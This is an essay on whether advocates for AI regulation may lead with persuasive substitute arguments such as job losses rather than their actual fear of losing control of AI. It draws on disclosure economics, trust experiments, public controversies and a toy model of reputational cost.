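*Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to the essay, objects that people normally reach a conclusion by intuition and look for the reasoning afterward. On this view, bias enters when they check the reasoning, because they may stop too early or replace an argument only when it fails to support their side. This is a fair defense of how Ruth may have come to fear loss of control, but not of her speech about layoffs, because its conclusion never depended on the arguments in it.

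### One argument from five

Suppose any argument for the license looks convincing to the senator with probability 0.6 if the license is a good idea and 0.3 if it is a bad one. He hears one at random, and it looks convincing. The odds that the license is a good idea double, because 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. If he was 50% confident that it was a good idea, he should now be 67% confident.

Now suppose that Ruth collects five such arguments and shows him one that looks convincing, if she has one. The chance that all five fall flat is 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, if the license is a good idea, and 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, if it is a bad one. The odds therefore rise by a factor of only

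(1 − 0.4⁵) ÷ (1 − 0.7⁵) = 0.990 ÷ 0.832 ≈ 1.19.

The senator should raise his confidence that the license is a good idea from 50% to 54%. Ruth would probably have found a convincing argument even if the license were a bad idea, so he learns little from her finding one.

| Arguments Ruth searches | Factor by which the odds rise | Senator's probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 67% |
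| 2 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 5 | 1.19 | 54% |
| 10 | 1.03 | 51% |
| 18 | 1.002 | 50% |

A weak best argument from a skilled advocate is strong evidence against her position. If she searched five arguments and found none convincing, a listener should lower the odds of that position by a factor of about 16.

These figures apply if the five arguments are independent, Ruth would have argued for the license either way, and the senator knows how many arguments she searched. If all five rest on the same study, either all of them hold up or none do, so searching gives her no extra choice and the factor stays at 2.

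The senator usually won't know how many arguments Ruth searched through. If he thinks a visitor is equally likely to have searched through five arguments or come across one by chance, the right factor is about 1.40. This gives too much weight to Ruth's argument, which deserves 1.19, and too little to that of a union economist who mentions the only argument he has come across, which deserves 2. When a listener can't tell who has selected their arguments, those who do make everyone else's less convincing.

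The listener can recover some of the lost evidence by asking for more arguments. If Ruth can produce three convincing arguments from her five, the odds rise by a factor of 4.2, compared with 8 if he had come across three convincing arguments at random.

The discount applies to the step from the layoff to the license. The example already assumes that Ruth describes the layoff truthfully, so checking her facts is less useful than it sounds. If the senator's staff can test that step, selection matters much less. Suppose an argument survives an afternoon of their scrutiny with probability 0.3 if the license is a good idea and 0.01 if it is a bad one. A surviving argument met at random multiplies the odds that the license is a good idea by 30, and one that Ruth picked from five still multiplies them by about 17. A valid proof from true premises needs no discount, because no amount of searching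 can produce one for a false conclusion.

Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument. The discount is for someone who is hearing only one side of an unfamiliar subject. A senator who has followed the debate about AI and jobs for years already knows the best replies to Ruth, so he has no reason to suspect she is hiding others and has to deal with her facts.

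Hearing from an opponent also helps. Courts rely on two biased sides, on the theory that at least one will have a motive to present each piece of evidence. An industry lobbyist will gladly show the senator the studies on jobs that Ruth left out. But both may avoid mentioning loss of control, Ruth because it might sound strange to the senator and the lobbyist because it might alarm him.

### When silence gives a seller away

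In theory, listeners can sometimes counter selection by assuming the worst about whatever a speaker leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose box could hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie, but may say as little as he likes. If he says "at least six," buyers conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. He therefore does best to disclose the number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can hide any of them but can't misreport them.

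The result requires that the speaker's claims be true, be easy to verify, and take almost no effort to explain. Listeners must also know that the speaker has the information and be able to notice when some of it is left out. Milgrom points out that the buyer in effect has to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests studying the case where the buyer can't verify how many data points the salesman has, but he doesn't pursue it.

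The senator is in that buyer's position, except that the buyer can see how big the box of apples is, while the senator can't see how many studies and drafts Ruth had to choose from. If she leaves out a study in which AI raised employment, he can't hold the omission against her unless he suspects the study exists.

Time is another obstacle. When the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's data points, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favorable ones and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A fifteen-minute meeting imposes the same kind of limit. Some reasons also take too long to explain. Grossman's example is a doctor who would have to give a patient years of medical training to explain his research on ulcers. The doctor could say he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient couldn't verify it.

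Buyers are right to assume the worst about what the apple seller conceals, because he hides only what would lower their opinion of the box. The same assumption can mislead listeners when a speaker replaces her actual reasons with more appealing ones. Ruth chose her arguments by what the audience likes, so she left out loss of control, the reason she finds strongest. A senator who assumed the worst about everything she omitted would conclude that the case for loss of control is poor.

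Selection doesn't always hurt the listener. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows in a theoretical model that campaigners and voters can both gain when campaigners use what they know about each voter to choose what to disclose. A parent with ten minutes to hear about AI risk may well prefer to hear about chatbots rather than export controls. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) proves that selection can make evidence more informative under some conditions, if the listener expects the selection.

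### What listeners did in experiments

Listeners in the laboratory discount selected evidence, but not enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which senders could reveal information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't skeptical enough when a sender disclosed nothing.

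In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of giving a speaker more evidence to choose from. They recruited 414 students and gave each a fixed role as sender or receiver. The sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, along with some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one or three of those balls. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. The receiver then guessed the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate.

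When the sender had only one ball, receivers who saw an A guessed 0.82 on average, almost exactly what the proportions imply. When the sender had 50 balls, they guessed 0.64. If every sender had shown the best ball, an A would have given almost no information, and the right guess would have been about 0.50. Some senders were more scrupulous, so the best guess was somewhat higher, but receivers in this version still guessed about 10 percentage points too high on average.

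When senders could show up to three of 50 balls, 17% of them generally showed their best balls if the urn was red but held back if it was yellow, although this earned them less. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception-averse. They made the evidence more informative than theory predicts, but receivers couldn't tell which senders they were. The correlation between the urn's color and the receivers' guesses fell from 0.59 when senders had three balls to choose from to 0.15 when they had 50.

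These students knew how many balls the sender had. The researchers note that real audiences often lack this kind of information, so the senator may well discount less than the students did, though the experiment didn't measure that. He would also have to notice that a whole subject was missing. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. Senders expected this to make receivers more suspicious of anything left out, especially when only one of the two was disclosed, but receivers didn't become more suspicious. If people listen to speeches the same way, hearing Ruth discuss jobs won't make the union branch wonder what she thinks about control.

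### What the audience doesn't learn

An advocate's stated reason is testimony as well as argument. The senator can't judge whether engineers can control a powerful AI model, but he can learn something from hearing that a person who has studied the question finds the danger decisive. Suppose that 60% of people who study the question for years would come to fear loss of control if the danger were serious, and 20% would if it weren't. Hearing from one such person that she fears it should triple the senator's odds that the danger is serious. If Ruth speaks only about layoffs, he misses this evidence. He may also wrongly conclude that a well-informed person considers unemployment the best reason to restrain AI.

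The mistake gets worse as more experts make the same choice. Ten experts might visit the senator, seven of whom campaign because of loss of control, two because of bioweapons and one because of jobs. If all ten open with jobs, he could reasonably conclude that experts agree that unemployment is the main danger. Anonymous surveys, such as the one of 1,580 AI researchers, can show him how many experts fear extinction, but not what convinced them. Testimony from ten people who got their fear from the same book should also count for less than testimony from ten who reached it separately.

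Critics lose the chance to test Ruth's actual reasons. If she argues for the license by citing layoffs, economists will examine her claims about jobs, but engineers who might have found a mistake in her thinking about control will never see it. Even if the economists prove her wrong about jobs, nobody will know any better whether the license is necessary. Ruth could also spend ten years on a campaign that a good objection would have ended in the first year.

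The case for loss of control is already in print, where any critic can find it, and this limits the harm that substitute arguments do to the wider debate. But the senator's staff, who will advise him on the license, will mostly examine what Ruth brings them.

None of the disclosure experiments measured these losses. The losses follow from treating a stated reason as evidence, and their size depends on how much listeners rely on experts.

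### Arguing until one believes it

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where organizers randomly assign experienced debaters to one side of a motion. The debaters' factual beliefs shifted toward the side they had to argue, and they became more confident in that side. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after debaters spent an hour hearing the other side and when the reward for accuracy was ten times higher. An earlier version, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), reports that debaters' attitudes, measured by their willingness to donate, also shifted.

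Unlike the debaters, Ruth already believes in the license, so the belief most likely to shift is her view of jobs. On the invented scale where she needs a total of 5 to keep campaigning, jobs counted for 2. If two years of speeches raised that to 5, the jobs argument would have become one of her actual reasons. She could then give the speech sincerely, though she might have learned nothing new about employment. The debating study covers single competitions, so we can only guess whether years of repetition have a larger effect.

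Shared substitute arguments may also hide disagreement among allies, though this claim rests only on reasoning. Suppose that half of Ruth's organization fears loss of control, the other half fears bioweapons, and everyone talks about jobs. They can work together for years without discovering the difference, because no speech or leaflet requires them to settle it. New staff who joined because of the leaflets may not know that either fear exists. Then a company offers to release a powerful open model trained without the dangerous biology, and the senator asks whether the organization objects. The members who fear bioweapons say no, which astonishes those who fear loss of control.

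## What happens to trust when the choice is noticed

The senator has learned that half of Ruth's organization objects to the open model for a reason none of its leaflets mention. He might shrug, because most people who visit him emphasize whatever they think he will like. Or he might have his staff recheck everything else she has told him. How much the substitute argument damages trust depends on which he does, and on whether he blames only Ruth or starts to doubt the next economist who brings up layoffs and the next engineer who brings up loss of control.

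### Who finds the gap

The people Ruth addresses are badly placed to notice her choice of argument. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (2000), Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani studied how people judge a salesperson who flatters a customer. People in the customer's position, who had other things to think about, found the salesperson more sincere than onlookers did, unless the ulterior motive was easy to see. The union branch members will be thinking about their jobs, while a reporter in the hall or a lobbyist for an AI company is freer to wonder why Ruth talks about layoffs to the union and chatbots in Washington.

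Anyone who hears both speeches can notice this without a leaked memo. Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner found in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013) that voters who received an appeal meant for another group penalized the candidate enough to cancel the gains from targeting. Those voters were reacting to a message that didn't suit them, not to a hidden motive. But a recording of Ruth's union speech could reach the senator's office as easily as a leaflet reaches the wrong voter.

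Many campaigners publish their methods. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* is a request for $52,750 from Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. The group proposed to test how messages about job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk affect people's willingness to sign a petition or join a campaign. It promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately, and offered to advise at least two large advocacy groups on their messages. The proposal is on a public funding site, where an opponent could find it with a search engine.

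Someone who discovers that layoffs are not Ruth's actual reason still has to work out what her reason is. If he also learns that she fears losing control of AI, he may think she is sincere but embarrassed. If he learns only that the jobs speech did best in a test, he may guess that a rival company pays her, which is worse than the truth.

### What experiments have measured

*Artful Paltering*, by Todd Rogers, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), reports two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a seller whose car has a history of engine trouble palters if he answers a buyer's question about problems by saying, truthfully, that it started easily on a freezing morning last week. Negotiators who paltered were likely to get more out of a deal than those who told the truth, but they also risked ending with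 no deal and a worse reputation.

Palterers judged their conduct by whether their statements were true, while the people they had misled judged it by the impression those statements gave. People also considered paltering especially unethical in answer to a direct question. Ruth would therefore take a larger risk if she gave a correct figure on layoffs when the union chair asked what worries her most than if she opened with that figure. But unlike the car buyer, who ends up with a bad car, union members whose jobs the license would protect may not feel cheated.

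An outright denial may do more lasting damage. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people repeatedly decide how much money to entrust to a partner. Trust recovered when a partner behaved selfishly and then reliably returned money, but it never fully recovered when the partner had also deceived them, even after an apology, a promise and a run of good behavior. If Ruth tells the senator "No, only about jobs" and he later finds out otherwise, a year of honest briefings may not restore his trust.

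Changing reasons in public also hurts leaders' reputations, at least when they had claimed a moral commitment. Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt combined 15 studies with 5,552 participants in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (2017). Audiences judged leaders who abandoned a moral stance to be more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than leaders who abandoned a pragmatic one. This held even among people who agreed with the leader's new view. An advocate who calls protecting workers a sacred duty, then switches to protecting children when jobs stop polling well, should expect a harsher reaction than if they had called protecting workers a sensible precaution.

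Other experiments found little or no penalty. For *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues had people fill in a hypothetical form, with one option already selected, about the medical care they would want at the end of life. The researchers told participants about the preselected option and let them revise their answers, but it still influenced what they chose. People can evidently know that someone arranged a choice to influence them and still go along with it. But these participants learned about the preselection from the researchers, and an audience may react differently if it learns of such a choice from the speaker's enemy.

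The closest test of whether a speaker's loss of credibility spreads to his allies is *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), by John Kotcher and colleagues. They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain finding to a call for a specific policy. His credibility was about equally high for five of the statements and lower when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly across the statements. So one speaker can lose credibility without his field losing any, at least when he argues openly.

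Research on moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy in terms of the audience's values instead of one's own, is closest to what Ruth does with the senator. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2015) found that conservatives became more favorable to same-sex marriage after reading an argument based on patriotism than after reading one based on fairness. They measured readers' political attitudes, but a conservative who then learned that the writer cared little about patriotism might keep his new opinion and despise the writer, or might reject both.

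Ruth could measure this by extending her message test. One group would hear only the layoffs speech, and another would also learn from her how and why she chose it. A third would learn the same facts from an industry lobbyist, and a fourth would hear about loss of control from the start. She would then ask everyone whether they believe the claim about layoffs, whether they trust her, whether they trust a different safety group, and how likely they think a loss of control is. The answers would show separately how exposure affects trust in her, trust in her allies and belief in the warning.

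### Weapons in Iraq and masks in 2020

In May 2003, two months after the United States invaded Iraq, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz told Vanity Fair why the government had stressed weapons of mass destruction. He said that officials had, for bureaucratic reasons, settled on "the one issue that everyone could agree on." Many people took this as a confession that the weapons were a pretext. But in the Pentagon's full transcript, he listed three fundamental concerns: the weapons, support for terrorism, and the treatment of the Iraqi people. He added that the third alone would not have justified risking American lives on that scale. The weapons may well have been among his actual reasons by the counterfactual test.

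The share of Americans who told Gallup that the Bush administration had deliberately misled them about the weapons rose from 31% in June 2003 to 50% in April 2005. Most of that rise probably had little to do with Wolfowitz's remark and came instead because inspectors had found no stockpiles and American soldiers were still dying.

The loss of trust also affected other leaders. In August 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked Parliament to support the principle of military action after a chemical attack in Syria. He acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and the House of Commons voted against him by 285 to 272. United Nations inspectors confirmed the next month that the attackers had used sarin, a nerve agent. Members of Parliament had other reasons to vote no, but Cameron's warning about chemical weapons was sound, and he faced suspicion he had not earned. He was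 not even from the same party as the prime minister who had taken Britain into Iraq.

The advice on face masks had a similar flaw. On February 29, 2020, US Surgeon General Jerome Adams told Americans to stop buying masks, writing that they were not effective at protecting the general public from the coronavirus. Five weeks later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that people wear cloth face coverings. In June, Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, said that officials had worried about a shortage of masks for hospitals. Many people concluded that the shortage had been the actual reason for the advice. Adams had mentioned the shortage in the same message, but only after the claim about effectiveness, which officials later had to take back.

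Polls by the health research organization KFF found that the share of Americans who trusted the CDC for reliable information on the virus fell from 83% in April 2020 to 67% in September. Masks can explain only some of the drop, which was larger among Republicans than among Democrats and came while President Trump was publicly contradicting the agency. The lead argument in both cases was also wrong, or at least badly overstated, so these cases are weak evidence about what happens when an advocate leads with a true argument that isn't her actual reason.

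### The "AI Panic Campaign"

In 2023 the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote two articles called "The AI Panic Campaign" about message tests that two small AI safety organizations, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, had published themselves. According to Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, she argued that the organizations tested narratives to manipulate opinion and win severe restrictions on AI research. One of her examples was a finding that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

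The organizations had hidden very little. The Campaign for AI Safety posted weekly updates on a public forum. In one, it reported that the phrase "God-like AI" had not been well received, especially by older people, and that no similar phrase did better at both winning agreement and raising concern. In *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org*, its coordinator, Nik Samoylov, said he was testing messages for a handbook on how to communicate existential risk and call for a moratorium. He invited readers to contribute narratives, linked to the results of a billboard test and mentioned a trial radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia.

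The Existential Risk Observatory studied news coverage of AI risk. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, presented its first test, on American and Dutch audiences. In April 2023 the Observatory showed each of 350 Americans, in seven groups of 50, one of seven published articles or videos about AI risk, and questioned them before and after. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose in every group. It rose most, by 11 percentage points, among those who read a Time article by Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut down AI development entirely.

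These groups were looking for better ways to state their actual reason. Weiss-Blatt had evidence that they tested messages and tailored their wording to each party, but not that they substituted other arguments for that reason. Her complaint still has some force, because a group that picks the phrase that raises the most concern is not choosing for accuracy. "God-like", for example, may raise concern without giving an accurate picture.

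The replies were mixed. On the podcast Keen On America, Keith Teare took the articles seriously enough to devote his newsletter to them. The host was less convinced, but after Weiss-Blatt joined the discussion he conceded that her analysis "isn't entirely absurd." She made related charges in Techdirt's *2023*, which traced half a billion dollars in effective altruist funding. A reader objected that the people she accused had made the same arguments for more than a decade, in low-paying jobs, before AI was fashionable.

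Ben's Bites, a newsletter about AI products, warned that its summary reflected Weiss-Blatt's point of view, then told readers to keep in mind that claims of existential risk in the mainstream media could be driven by lobbyists. That advice applies to anyone who raises the danger, including people who have never tested a message. Although the groups had stated their real concern and published their methods, the advice still cast some suspicion on the concern itself.

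The Observatory's own results suggest that distrust may weaken a warning. After reading or watching a piece from The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time, about half of the participants ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction, compared with about 30% for two pieces from Fox News. More than 80% trusted the first four outlets to some degree, and an average of 58% trusted Fox. The pieces also differed in content and in whom they quoted, so the gap can't be attributed to trust alone. But if distrust does weaken a warning, an advocate who loses trust over layoffs will also be less persuasive when she finally talks about loss of control.

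### Which study Andrew Ng meant

By 2026 critics were accusing safety groups of choosing arguments for their persuasiveness rather than giving their actual reasons. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng objects to organizations that survey people to find messages that will turn them against AI. He cites "a large study" by "a UK group" and thanks Weiss-Blatt's AI Panic blog. He reports that warnings of extinction largely failed in the study, while messages about AI-enabled warfare and environmental concerns did better. He adds that messages about job loss and harm to children motivate people to act.

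He doesn't name the study, but it is almost certainly Social Change Lab's *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* Weiss-Blatt wrote about it that spring and treated it as a sign that "doomers" were changing their message, according to Reletter's listing of her posts, *AI PANIC*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index and human extinction scored 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

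Ng's sentence about jobs and children doesn't match this trial's results well. Job loss scored 58, which the founder calls surprisingly low. Harm to relationships scored 38, and the founder says the trial did not cover children and AI companions. The sentence does match the American survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which jobs and children ranked highest. Ng may have combined the two studies, or may have had other evidence for the sentence.

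Ng is right that researchers with an interest in AI safety look for the harms that move people. It is harder to tell whether anyone is substituting those harms for their actual reasons. Social Change Lab also studies climate and animal campaigns, and we can't tell from its funding request what its staff think about extinction. Campaigners who worry about data centers could use the same results to express their actual reason more effectively.

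Ng also tells his readers to expect a flood of such messages, and says he considers whether the coalition is "just promoting whatever concerns they think will sway the public." He accepts that job losses are tragic and that children's welfare matters. But a reader who takes his advice will be warier of the next person who raises either subject, and that person may be the union economist, whose stated reason was always the real one. Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction, so an advocate who has that fear and wants his respect would do best to tell him about it, even though he finds that risk the least believable.

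### The charge that extinction is the pretext

Other critics see the opposite substitution. They think AI companies talk about extinction because it serves their business, and would rather not discuss near-term harms. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Weiss-Blatt collected remarks by OpenAI's Sam Altman, such as his description of the bad case as "lights out for all of us," and presented them as marketing.

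In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives direct attention to a spectacular future harm, whereas tobacco companies fought regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of present harm. In March 2023, Elon Musk and others signed a letter calling for a moratorium on the most powerful models, but none of them stopped building. European officials were then negotiating the AI Act, a law concerned with documented problems such as discrimination. By talking about the end of civilization, executives could make those problems look small and present themselves as the only people able to control the technology.

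As a precedent, Kayser-Bril says that Musk promoted the hyperloop, a theoretical transport system, in 2013 to derail plans for a high-speed train in California. He also points to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who repeated the warning of extinction in September 2023 and seconds later praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. He thinks the executives probably kept telling the story because they saw that it worked, which required no secret plan.

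The failure to pause is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks, because an executive who feared extinction but expected his rivals to carry on might keep building, just as one who feared nothing would. Even if the companies benefited, that doesn't establish their motive. A law professor writing in Undark, who knows many of the people who signed the May 2023 statement on extinction, thinks most of them are genuinely concerned but that market forces also helped produce the statement. One person can have both a sincere fear and a financial incentive to express it, as Ruth might if her salary depends on donors who share her fear.

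Weiss-Blatt notes in Techdirt's recap of 2023 that many signers of the March letter did not believe AI threatened humanity's existence, and signed to draw attention to other risks that worried them. If they endorsed the letter's warning about humanity for that purpose, extinction was the substitute argument and a near-term harm was their actual reason.

At the University of Zurich, Fabrizio Gilardi and Emma Hoes tested part of the charge in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential threats made participants more worried about those threats, but they remained much more concerned about present problems, such as biased decisions and job losses. The university reports that awareness of those problems persisted. This counts against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public. But Kayser-Bril's claim is mostly about politicians,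 who have limited time to write laws, and the experiments didn't include them.

The pretext charge can make people distrust Ruth even if she is completely open. Politico's September poll and Engagious' first focus groups found that some people already discount AI executives' warnings. If Ruth tells such people that she fears extinction, they may mistake her actual reason for a pretext and wonder which company she works for. She can respond by saying who pays her and by supporting rules that the companies oppose, but she wouldn't have faced this suspicion if she had talked about layoffs instead.

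### Whether trust fell

Weiss-Blatt predicted at the end of 2023 that the campaign might backfire, and a year later she wrote in Techdirt's *2024* that it had. She cited the veto of SB 1047, regrets about the European AI Act and an incoming American administration with little patience for warnings of doom. These were political defeats, but she doesn't measure whether people trusted safety advocates less, and the critics she quotes mostly objected to strict or unclear rules and their effect on innovation. One reader disputed her claim that the panic had fallen, writing, "If anything, it's higher than it was." Another predicted that the "doomers" would soon ally themselves with people worried about bias and misinformation, once they realized it was "the only way in."

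Belief in the danger mostly grew. The Campaign for AI Safety had run its radio advertisement in Australia. In a 2023 poll with the Campaign, Roy Morgan found that 20% of Australians saw a risk of human extinction from AI within two decades. When Roy Morgan (2025) asked 1,413 Australians the same question in October 2025, 25% saw that risk. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. About 7% named AI at first, 12% in April 2023, and 34% in 2026.

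At least one figure points the other way. The founder's post cites the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey as showing that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The founder attributes the drop to the extinction message failing to connect, not to advocates losing trust. The drop would also be hard to reconcile with the 2026 polls unless concern had rebounded sharply.

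Support for regulation also looks strong. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that, three months after Ng's essay, 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. By September, Fortune (2026) was describing extinction as a subject politicians could now raise safely, citing Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz as evidence.

None of these polls asked about trust in advocates. A voter can believe in the danger, want an off switch and still consider the campaigners manipulative. Belief in the danger might also have risen faster without the accusations against them. Most voters have probably never heard of Weiss-Blatt's articles or Ng's essay, whose readers are disproportionately people who work with AI or write about it. If those readers lost trust, national poll results would barely change, but Ruth would notice when a senator's technology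 adviser declined to meet her.

### A toy model of the trust cost

All the numbers in this model are invented. Suppose Ruth gains 10 units of support per period from open advocacy and 14 from a substitute argument. In each period there is some chance that somebody exposes the substitute. If that happens, she gains only 4 per period from the next period on. She also discounts future support. With a discount factor of 0.95, a unit of support next period is worth 0.95 now, and a unit the period after that is worth 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

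She gains 14 − 10 = 4 by using the substitute for one period. If she is exposed, she loses 10 − 4 = 6 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.95, all the later periods together are worth 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 times one period, so her total loss is 6 × 19 = 114. She therefore does worse with the substitute once the chance of exposure exceeds 4 ÷ 114, or about 3.5% per period. If a period is a month, that is roughly a 35% chance over a year.

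At a discount factor of 0.8, the later periods are worth only 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 times one period. Exposure reduces Ruth's total support by 24, and the threshold rises to 4 ÷ 24, or about 17%. The table compares her total support if she uses the substitute until someone exposes it with her total if she is always open.

| Chance of exposure per period | Substitute, factor 0.95 (open: 200) | Substitute, factor 0.8 (open: 50) |
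|---|---|---|
| 2% | 225 | 66 |
| 5% | 183 | 62 |
| 10% | 149 | 56 |
| 20% | 122 | 48 |

Believing that the deadline is short has the same effect as a low discount factor. If Ruth thinks each period has a 5% chance of being the last in which persuasion matters, because AI systems escape control or governments settle the question, she should use 0.95. If she thinks the chance is 20%, she should use 0.8. If she knows a period is the last, exposure does her no harm, so the substitute is always a better choice for her than her actual reason.

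So the advocates who expect catastrophe soonest have the strongest reason to use a substitute, and a listener who knows their expectations has a reason to suspect them before any substitute is exposed. They also lose the most if they are wrong about the deadline. Suppose the chance of exposure is 10% and Ruth uses 0.8 when 0.95 is correct. She chooses the substitute because she expects 56 from it and 50 from openness, but she actually gets 149, and openness would have given her 200.

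The result depends heavily on how much support an exposed advocate keeps, which the experiments don't establish. If people mostly don't mind and Ruth still earns 9 after exposure, the threshold at a factor of 0.95 rises to 21%. If she falls to 4 but recovers fully after five periods, it is about 16%. The study of medical forms gives some reason to expect that people mostly won't mind, while *Promises and Lies* gives some reason to doubt a full recovery after a lie.

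The model also leaves out losses to anyone but Ruth. If exposing her makes each of five allied groups lose 1 unit per period, the movement loses 11 units per period, including Ruth's 6, and its threshold is 1.9%. At a 3% chance of exposure, the substitute is good for Ruth but bad for the movement. The chance of exposure also rises with the number of people who know how she chose the speech. If 20 people know, and each has a 0.2% chance per period of revealing it, the combined chance is 3.9%, which is above Ruth's own threshold. Exposure is more likely in a larger campaign because it has more staff, consultants and enemies.

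Open advocates can face accusations too, as the Campaign for AI Safety found, but the model assumes these never hurt them. It also counts all support equally, although some of the 14 units may go to a retraining fund instead of the license. Finally, it includes only two choices for Ruth, when she could also tell the union branch about layoffs first and then about loss of control. That might earn her 12 units, and a reporter who looked into it would find only what she had already said.

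## What honesty asks of an advocate

Suppose Ruth knew that nobody would ever find out how she chose her speech, so she would lose no trust. The union members would still have voted to help her without knowing why she came, and if they did know, some would say she had wronged them. Whether they would be right depends on how much an advocate owes her listeners, and people who urge advocates to give their true reasons disagree about that.

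### Five versions of the norm

Suppose that the figures in the layoffs speech are correct and that Ruth believes the license would save some jobs. The true-reasons norm is the rule that advocates should give their actual reasons. It has at least five versions, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Version | What Ruth must do at the branch | Does the layoffs speech pass? |
|---|---|---|
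| Say nothing false | Give correct figures and make no claim she disbelieves | Yes |
| Create no false belief about your motives | Make sure members don't leave thinking she came because of layoffs | Probably not |
| Give your actual reason when asked | Name loss of control if the chair asks what worries her most | Yes, unless someone asks and she dodges |
| Volunteer it | Mention loss of control unprompted and say that it matters most to her | No |
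| Lead with it | Open with loss of control and come to layoffs later | No |

The weakest version forbids Ruth's claim about the town's wells, because she doubted it, but would let her tell the branch, "I met forty people this year who lost their jobs to software. In June I gave up my own job to campaign for this license." Both sentences might be true, but together they would mislead the members about why she quit.

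Whether she creates a false belief depends on her audience as well as her words. If someone asked members afterward why she wants the license and 80 out of 100 said "to protect jobs," she would have misled most of them. If the poster had named an organization famous for warning about extinction, perhaps only 20 would give that answer. By this standard, the same speech could be honest in one town but not in another.

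A duty to answer questions protects only the members who ask, and those who suspect nothing have no reason to ask. Ruth could tell everyone her main worry in about fifteen seconds: "I'm most afraid that we may lose control of these systems. I'm talking about jobs because you are already losing them, and I think the license would help with both."

Honesty does not seem to require Ruth to lead with loss of control. A doctor who is mainly worried about a patient's heart can start with the sore knee he came in about, as long as she gets to the heart. But to volunteer her reason properly, Ruth has to convey how much it matters to her. If she mumbles her fifteen seconds on it at the end, the members may take them for a formality.

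### Whether silence is a lie

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Leahy and Alfour count hiding a belief as lying if it predictably misleads people. By that definition, Ruth lies to the branch, since she can foresee what the members will say at the door. It makes no difference that her silence doesn't feel like lying to her, or that she wants influence for a good cause. They propose that people publicly state their true beliefs about grave matters, without waiting to be asked.

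One commenter answered that he takes iron supplements once a week and rarely mentions it. People predictably assume he doesn't, but nobody would call him a liar. He thought the definition should draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners expect speakers to give as much information as the conversation calls for. This is a good correction, but it doesn't excuse Ruth. She is asking the members for political support and telling them why they should give it, so they can fairly expect to hear her main reason.

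Another commenter pointed out that people campaign for partial cuts in nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be better. They mislead nobody, because everyone assumes they want world peace. He conceded that there is probably less common knowledge about what AI advocates want. Few union members will have guessed that a woman showing them a chart of layoffs is thinking about extinction.

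A third commenter, who had talked to a number of people in AI policy while evaluating a grant, guessed that many who argue for regulation by citing bioweapons fear an AI takeover more. He didn't consider the omission a lie, because they do believe in the danger from bioweapons and people in politics normally leave things out. But he thought they would be lying if someone asked them directly about takeover and they implied that the risk was lower than they believed. He suspected that many of them would do this, but said he had no specific evidence.

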